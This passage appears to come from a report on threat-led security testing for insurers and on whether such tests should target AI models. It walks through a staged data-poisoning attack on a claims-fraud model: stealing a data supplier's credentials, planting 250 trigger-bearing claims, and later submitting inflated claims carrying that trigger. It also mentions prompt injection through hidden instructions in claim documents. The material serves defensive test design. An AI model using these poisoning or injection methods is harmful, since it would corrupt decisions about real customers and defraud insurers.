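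Some officials doubt that supervisors have the right tools. White (2026), in *Global Finance Watchdogs Struggle to Mitigate Growing Cyber Risks, Official Warns*, reported a speech on 3 December by Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for the global financial system. Moloney said it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". He was speaking mainly about banks and the rapid progress in hacking and breaking encryption, including with quantum computers.

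Moloney also doubted that extra capital was necessarily the right way to make banks resilient to cyberattacks, although Australia's supervisor required Medibank to hold more. He added that governments treat cyber risk as a national security issue and may disagree about what to do, which makes common standards harder to write.

### Whether a test can target a model

All of these statements concern attackers who use AI. A test could simulate such an attacker thoroughly without ever touching the insurer's own models.

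The Hong Kong and EU definitions both start with critical functions and the systems that support them, and they do not exclude models. If an insurer uses a fraud model to decide which claims to pay without review, the model clearly supports a critical function. The insurer could set a flag such as "get a false claim approved" alongside the more usual "reach the claims database".

Three things make simulated attacks less likely to target AI models in practice. First, Hong Kong's rules on the exercise don't mention AI models, so an insurer has to think of including them. Second, testers can qualify without knowing anything about machine learning. The EU's list of skills includes deceiving staff, breaking into buildings and analysing vulnerabilities, but not poisoning a model. Third, scenarios have to reflect real threats, and there are few documented attacks on insurers' models. An intelligence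 provider may therefore leave such attacks out, in which case the tests won't produce evidence about them either.

The Bank's summary of the 2025 tests mentions that firms increasingly rely on AI and that attackers use it, but does not mention AI as a target. Australia's letter and Bermuda's draft guidance cover attacks on models, but neither requires threat-led tests of models.

### A claims model reached through a data supplier

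Suppose a motor insurer buys data from a company that collects settled repair claims from garages. The supplier sends a weekly file with each claim marked honest or fraudulent, and the insurer adds it to the data it uses to regularly retrain its fraud model. A test team wants to find out whether a fraud ring could use the supplier to make the model approve inflated invoices.

The supplier agrees to the test, and one of its managers joins the control team.

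| Week | What the testers do | What the insurer's alarms show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Identify the employee who sends the files and steal that person's password | Nothing, because this happens at the supplier |
| 4 to 5 | Log in and add 250 "honest" claims with a hidden trigger to the insurer's copy of the file | A normal file from an approved sender |
| 6 to 10 | Wait for the insurer to retrain the model | Nothing |
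| 11 to 12 | Submit inflated claims that carry the trigger | Ordinary claims through the usual form |

#### Waiting for retraining

The planted claims have no effect until the insurer retrains its model, which in this plan must happen in weeks 6 to 10. If the test starts at a random point in the retraining cycle, the chance of retraining in those five weeks depends on how often the insurer retrains.

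| Retraining | Chance that it falls within the five weeks |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 100% |
| Quarterly | 38% |
| Yearly | 10% |

The control team could time the test to fit the retraining schedule, or extend the test, since 12 weeks is only the minimum. It could also bring the retraining forward, but that might alert the staff responsible for the model. If the test ends before the retraining and the testers forget to remove their records, the model could learn the trigger when no one is monitoring it.

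#### Damage to the live model

If the insurer does retrain in time, the test has poisoned a model that makes decisions about real customers. The EU rules prohibit testers from making uncontrolled changes to data or systems. They also require the control team to consider the risks of corrupted data, incomplete restoration and harm to third parties. A controlled change might be allowed, but it would be hard to justify if the model pays claims automatically.

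Testers must remove any backdoors and malware after a test. They can delete a program they installed, but deleting the 250 planted claims doesn't remove the trigger, because the model has already learned from them. The insurer would have to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it without those claims, and recheck any decisions the altered model made. An insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year would have about 3,850 to recheck if the altered model ran for two weeks.

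The testers must also alter only this insurer's copy of the file. If they changed the supplier's main database, they could poison the models of every other insurer that buys the data.

#### Alarms in the wrong place

The defenders in a threat-led test usually watch networks, computers and user accounts. This attack doesn't look unusual in any of them, so the defenders could miss it even if they did their jobs perfectly.

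The data scientists who retrain the model and the investigators who review suspicious claims have the best chance of noticing the attack, but they aren't normally part of the blue team. If only security staff take part in the final review, they may reach the useful conclusion that the supplier needs better passwords, but not ask why nobody checked 250 unusual claims before they went into the training data.

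#### Attacks that fit better

Other attacks on models suit the usual format better, because they don't require retraining or change the model.

| Attack | How well it fits a live test |
|---|---|
| Manipulated claim | Well. The model responds at once, and the control team can stop the payment |
| Prompt injection | Well, if the control team can block any harmful action |
| Copying a tariff | Very well. Testers can collect quotes without changing anything and see whether anyone notices |
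| Membership inference | Partly. Testers need people whose records they may lawfully use |
| Data poisoning | Badly, for the reasons above |

An insurer that wants to include AI in its next test could therefore start with a claim document that contains a hidden instruction. It might have the result the same day, and the attack tests something that its usual exercises probably don't.

### Replicas, marker records and model red teams

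For poisoning, an insurer needs to assess separately whether an outsider can get false records into the training data and what those records would do to the model.

Testers can answer the second question safely on a replica, like the copy in the planted-record test based on ETSI's standard. They can retrain it immediately instead of waiting for the normal schedule, and repeat the attack with 50, 100 and 500 records to see how many it takes. Hong Kong allows a close replica if testing the live component would have an unacceptable operational impact, so an insurer there could probably count the replica test as part of its exercise. The EU rules call for tests of live production systems, so an EU insurer would have to run the replica test in addition to those.

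A replica doesn't show whether the supplier's security would stop the attackers or whether staff would notice the records. It can also give a misleading result if it leaves out checks that the live process performs. Because it contains real claims, it gives attackers another target and needs the same protection as the original.

To test whether an attacker could get false records into the training data, testers place a few harmless, easily identifiable marker records in the live file, such as 20 claims for vehicles that don't exist. If 18 of the 20 reach the training data, the insurer's checks stopped only two. The control team keeps a list of the marker records and removes them before the next retraining.

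This method doesn't show how poisoned data would affect the model. It can also make the defences look better than they are, because a simple registration check would catch a vehicle that doesn't exist but not a real vehicle with a false repair history. Testers could use real vehicles with their owners' permission, but the markers would then be harder to find and remove. The insurer must also keep the markers out of other systems that use the same file, such as the one that calculates its provisions.

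A separate model red team is a group of machine-learning specialists who attack a copy of the model, usually with full knowledge of how it works. They can try poisoning, manipulated claims and data leaks in one exercise, and they are more likely than network specialists to find an unusual weakness. But the people who run the model normally have to provide the copy, so they know about the exercise, and it is a poor test of how they would respond to a real attack. Full knowledge can also make an attack look easier than it would be for an outsider. The findings may go out of date when the insurer next retrains the model.

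A large insurer would probably do best to combine two tests. The threat-led team would try to get marker records through the supplier, while the model specialists poisoned a replica with records that could have taken the same route. If both succeeded, the insurer would have good evidence that the whole attack could work, without poisoning its live model. The data scientists and fraud investigators could then join the final review to work out which check should have caught the records. A smaller insurer could try the marker records alone, since these need only a cooperative supplier and someone to keep the list.
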